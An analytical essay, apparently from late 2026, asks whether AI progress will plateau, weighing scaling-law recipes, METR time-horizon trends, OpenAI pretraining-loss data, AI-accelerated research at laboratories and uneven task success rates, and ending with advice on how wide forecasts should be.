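Individual models often plateau, as the results from advertising and driving show. In a 2024 post on their blog, AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised the possibility that large language models (LLMs) will too: "Every traditional machine learning model eventually plateaus; maybe LLMs are no different." But if developers can replace whatever has stopped helping, plateaus in individual models are weak evidence that the whole field will stop improving. Since 2024, the largest laboratories have mostly managed to make such replacements.

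### The case for a general plateau

Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, which hardly matters to users. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that users care about new abilities, and that no law guarantees these will keep appearing. They also suspected that language models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data. If they are right, more data will stop helping once new data adds no new tasks.

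New data was also getting harder to find. YouTube has about 150 billion minutes of video, but much of it contains no usable speech. They estimated that transcribing all of it would yield far less than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had used to train Llama 3. They expected synthetic data to fill specific gaps, not to replace human text. They did not say when the plateau would come, and thought that models might still be scaled up by a factor of a hundred or so, or that scaling might already be over.

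The news reports of late 2024, including the one about OpenAI's disappointing Orion model, seemed to support them. Developers then relied more on reinforcement learning and on reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that these methods also give poor returns because their costs rise exponentially, and that running some models for an hour now costs nearly as much as paying a person.

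In reply to the 2024 reports, Gwern said that returns had diminished from the start, but that explains only the expected slowing along one curve. A stronger reply is that developers can move to a different curve. When Meta's advertising model stopped benefiting from extra parameters, later teams changed its design and inputs, and the error fell again. Developers of language models can also change the data, the training objective or the time a model spends reasoning. Synthetic text has proved more useful than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In the 2026 experiments by Roberts and colleagues, training only on rewritten documents halved the loss on code.

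The sceptical argument therefore holds only if the alternatives run out too. They often do for a product team with one dataset and a small budget, but a laboratory with billions of dollars to spend usually has something else to try.

### One curve and a succession of curves

A scaling law describes one recipe, meaning a particular combination of architecture, kind of data and training method. A chart of the best AI systems by release date connects points from many recipes. Suppose that with the current recipe

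reducible loss = A·C^(−a)

where C is computation. If a new recipe reaches the same loss with 1/k of the computation, its curve is

reducible loss = A·(k·C)^(−a)

The exponent has not changed, so returns diminish as fast as before, but better training recipes multiply the effect of computation. With an exponent of 0.05, close to the one Kaplan and colleagues measured, the reducible loss falls by about 7% a year if a laboratory quadruples its computation each year and keeps the same recipe. If it also triples the recipe's efficiency each year, the loss falls by about 12% a year.

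The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its recipe is more than ten times as efficient as those behind leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The recipe matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation. With an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the reducible loss by 11%, as a tenfold increase in computation would, but without the added cost.

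A trend of this kind can continue after any one recipe has stopped improving, but it depends on researchers finding new recipes and companies paying for more computation, and no law guarantees that it will continue. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with the clock speeds of computer processors and the speed of airliners, which stopped rising largely because manufacturers decided that going faster wasn't worth the cost. They point out that nothing in the earlier trends showed that they were about to end. This part of their argument is still sound, and it applies to the trends that have continued since 2024.

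### Time horizons

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and uses their times to estimate how long each task takes a person. It then runs a model on each task several times and fits an S-shaped curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI can work.

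The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the more recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and, by November 2026, up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

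*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, had already calculated a tenfold yearly pace. It predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The reasoning resembles Ord's. A company can easily multiply a small part of its budget by ten, but not a large part. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

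The cost of running the models could still make the trend unsustainable. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this, and one reader proposed checking whether the cost of an attempt doubles faster than the time horizon. If the cost doubles every 3 months and the horizon every 3.6 months, then after a year models attempt tasks 10 times as long at 16 times the cost, so each hour of human work costs 1.6 times as much to replace. If the cost doubles more slowly than the horizon, replacing an hour of human work gets cheaper.

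Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three of four measures, starting at about the time that reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived. The fourth measure uses scores from WeirdML V2, which have followed a straight line. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, which would mean that progress sped up mainly where they directed their effort.

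None of these measurements rules out a later plateau. METR does not fit a curve with a ceiling because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The table compares an exponential trend with two curves that start at the same point and grow at nearly the same rate at first, but eventually level off.

| Exponential trend | Ceiling of 100,000 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours |
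|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 27 hours | 27.0 hours | 26.3 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 990 hours | 500 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 9,091 hours | 909 hours |

At 27 hours the curves differ by less than 3%, far less than the measurement uncertainty. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the exponential trend would rise from 27 hours to 10,000 hours in about two and a half years. The lowest curve would then be one-eleventh as high.

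METR's method may also make the trend look smoother than it is. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR tests mainly models that it expects to set a new record, on the kinds of task where developers are trying to improve performance, and the S-shaped fit turns each additional solved task into a fairly regular increase in the horizon. This could explain much of why the line is so straight, but not the progress itself, since the models do solve more tasks, and longer ones, than their predecessors did.

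### The record of pretraining loss

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the pretraining losses OpenAI recorded for 13 models on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The 2024 reports that pretraining at OpenAI had stalled therefore seem to have been right. But OpenAI's models became much more capable in those years through reinforcement learning, reasoning and other work done after pretraining, so anyone who inferred from the stall that progress would stop was wrong. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

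Ord has raised the possibility that the long flat stretch is partly an artifact, though Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the whole text equally well has a loss per token about 11% higher, or 1.01 instead of 0.91. At 0.022 a year, that increase could hide more than four years of progress. However, a tokenizer change in 2024 cannot explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026.

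### Why progress sped up

Whether the faster pace will last depends on its cause. OpenAI attributes the drop in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI doing part of the research, though AI has made meaningful design contributions to the newest models. LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then fixed the problem in about March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and scaled up quickly with computing capacity it already had.

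If gw is right, much of the steep drop was catching up, and the decline will slow once the backlog is gone. A forecaster might then prefer the average over the whole record. Three and a quarter years at the old rate and nine months at the new one average about 0.05 a year, which is more than twice the old rate but only a third of the new one.

Stronger evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic comes from METR, which examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarizes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computation as the reason and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use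 of its own AI.

Outsiders can't check that attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano conclude that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both explanations could be partly right, since a company can spend more and also get more research out of each dollar. METR found no strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

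AI that helps find new recipes weakens the sceptical argument, because it makes developers less likely to run out of them. They could still run out, since experiments take computation and time, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

### Loss as a measure of capability

OpenAI wants laboratories to use pretraining loss as a common measure and to agree on limits that none of them will pass until they can monitor their models better. It argues that major abilities have followed from improvements in pretraining loss. For example, its models began to solve important open problems in mathematics once it upgraded to one with a loss of about 0.76. It expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

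A model's loss is easier to forecast than its abilities, but even the date when the loss will reach a given value is uncertain. A loss of 0.76 would fall to 0.70 in about five months at a rate of 0.156 a year, and in almost three years at 0.022 a year. Neither calculation shows what a model with a loss of 0.70 could do, since new abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly.

OpenAI acknowledges that loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, and that it misses the large benefit of reasoning before answering. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, for example, have similar losses but very different abilities. Losses are also hard to compare between laboratories, which use different tokenizers and training data. Microsoft could make such a comparison for its MAI-2 base model, which had a loss of 0.819, only because it used OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI gave it access to the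 test text. Measuring loss per byte instead of per token would solve the tokenizer problem, but differences in training data would still distort comparisons, as they did with the C4 and RedPajama models.

Jared Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws for language models at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic, replied in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection applies specifically to limits on pretraining loss, because a laboratory that must not lower its loss any further can still make its models more capable after pretraining.

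These objections are reasons not to use loss as the only measure of progress. Loss is still a good way to check whether pretraining has plateaued, as long as the test text and tokenizer stay the same.

### Uneven success within one percentage

Product teams want to know whether AI can do a particular task, which an overall score may not tell them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often coding agents, AI systems that program on their own, complete tasks assigned by the company's researchers. Between March and October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A breakdown by kind of work shows much larger differences; its figures for technical questions and training environments come from an article on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких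 исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The 46% figure would badly mislead a company that wanted an agent to write serving code. Broader categories also hide some of the variation. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

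The rise over time is also hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do, as OpenAI warns. Suppose agents always complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If monitoring grows from 30% to 50% of the work and serving makes up the rest, overall success rises from 41% to 52%, although the agents haven't improved. Success can also fall while agents improve, if researchers respond by giving them harder work.

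METR's time horizons average over similar differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The "50% chance of success" therefore describes these tasks as a group, but not most of them individually.

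METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can usually check. Agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result. According to one of METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. In METR's November 2026 update, models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

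Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark trend with companies' records. Agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length using human testers who are new to each project, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to messier work and errors in the extrapolation. The gap also widened between June and October 2026, so forecasters can't safely assume that real work lags behind the benchmark by a fixed number of months.

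### From half the time to nearly always

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's headline figure sets a low bar by requiring only 50% success, that it covers only software, and that some of the progress comes from tools such as code interpreters instead of larger models. The objection about reliability matters a great deal for forecasts, because many products need an AI that is right far more than half the time. The objection about tools matters little for a forecast of what AI systems will do, because adding tools is one way developers leave an old curve.

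The S-shaped curve that METR fits to each model can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks 1/99 as long. A horizon of 27 hours then corresponds to about 16 minutes at 99%. The table shows how long after reaching 50% on a given length of task models would reach higher levels, if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

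| Required success | Delay if β is 1 | Delay if β is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 12 months |
| 95% | 15 months | 25 months |
| 99% | 24 months | 40 months |

Claude Mythos Preview's horizons, about 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%, imply a β close to 1, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Real work may have a lower β, because some short tasks are difficult for reasons unrelated to their length. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. The last row is therefore an extrapolation in two directions, and a company that needs 99% has to test its own task.

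### Capability and business results

Capable AI does not automatically raise profits. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that capability was no longer the main barrier to adoption, because companies had not built many useful applications that existing models already made possible, partly because of the cost. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) is consistent with this. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed flat at 37% while time horizons were growing about tenfold a year.

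OpenAI's own researchers value the technology far more. In a company survey, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 30% of the team's computing power. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day. These researchers know the tools well and do work that is well suited to AI, so their experience may show what other companies can eventually expect, or only that software research is unusually easy to speed up.

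The flat profit figure is poor evidence of a plateau in capability. Booking.com's experiments showed that a more accurate model can leave sales unchanged, and companies need time to reorganize their work around a new tool. The survey also counts companies with any effect on profit, so it would miss growing benefits at companies that already had some. For the same reasons, rapid gains in capability are a weak basis for predicting that profits will soon rise.

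### Which forecasts should be wider

Plateaus in practice should barely change a forecast of a broad aggregate, such as the pretraining loss of the best model or its average score across hundreds of tasks. These measures combine many skills, which smooths out jumps and plateaus in individual skills, and they reflect whichever training recipe is currently best. A plateau in one company's click predictor is therefore almost no evidence about either measure. A forecaster should base the range on the aggregate's own uncertainties, including unknown floors and changes in research effort.

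A forecast for one task should have a much wider range than a forecast of average performance, because the trend in the average doesn't show whether the task is among the third of tasks that a model always completes or the third that it always fails. A forecast for one product should be wider still, because the product also depends on its own data and on how users respond. The forecast of when a company can rely on AI for a particular job should have the widest range, because that date depends on the task, the required success rate and the pace of general progress, and the errors in estimating these multiply.

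The forecast range should widen in both directions. A team whose model has failed at a task for a year may conclude that success is decades away, shortly before a new model passes the threshold. A team that has just seen a sudden improvement may expect another one soon, even though the next skill its model needs is much rarer.

Recent forecasts of the general trend have also missed in both directions. The old doubling time of seven months predicted that horizons would grow from one hour in March 2025 to about 7 hours by November 2026, but the best public models reached up to 27 hours. Naam recounts that the AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, had models by late 2026 completing tasks that take people months, which was much too high. The new rate of decline in pretraining loss, 0.156 a year, cannot last either, because it would bring a loss of 0.76 to zero in less than five years.
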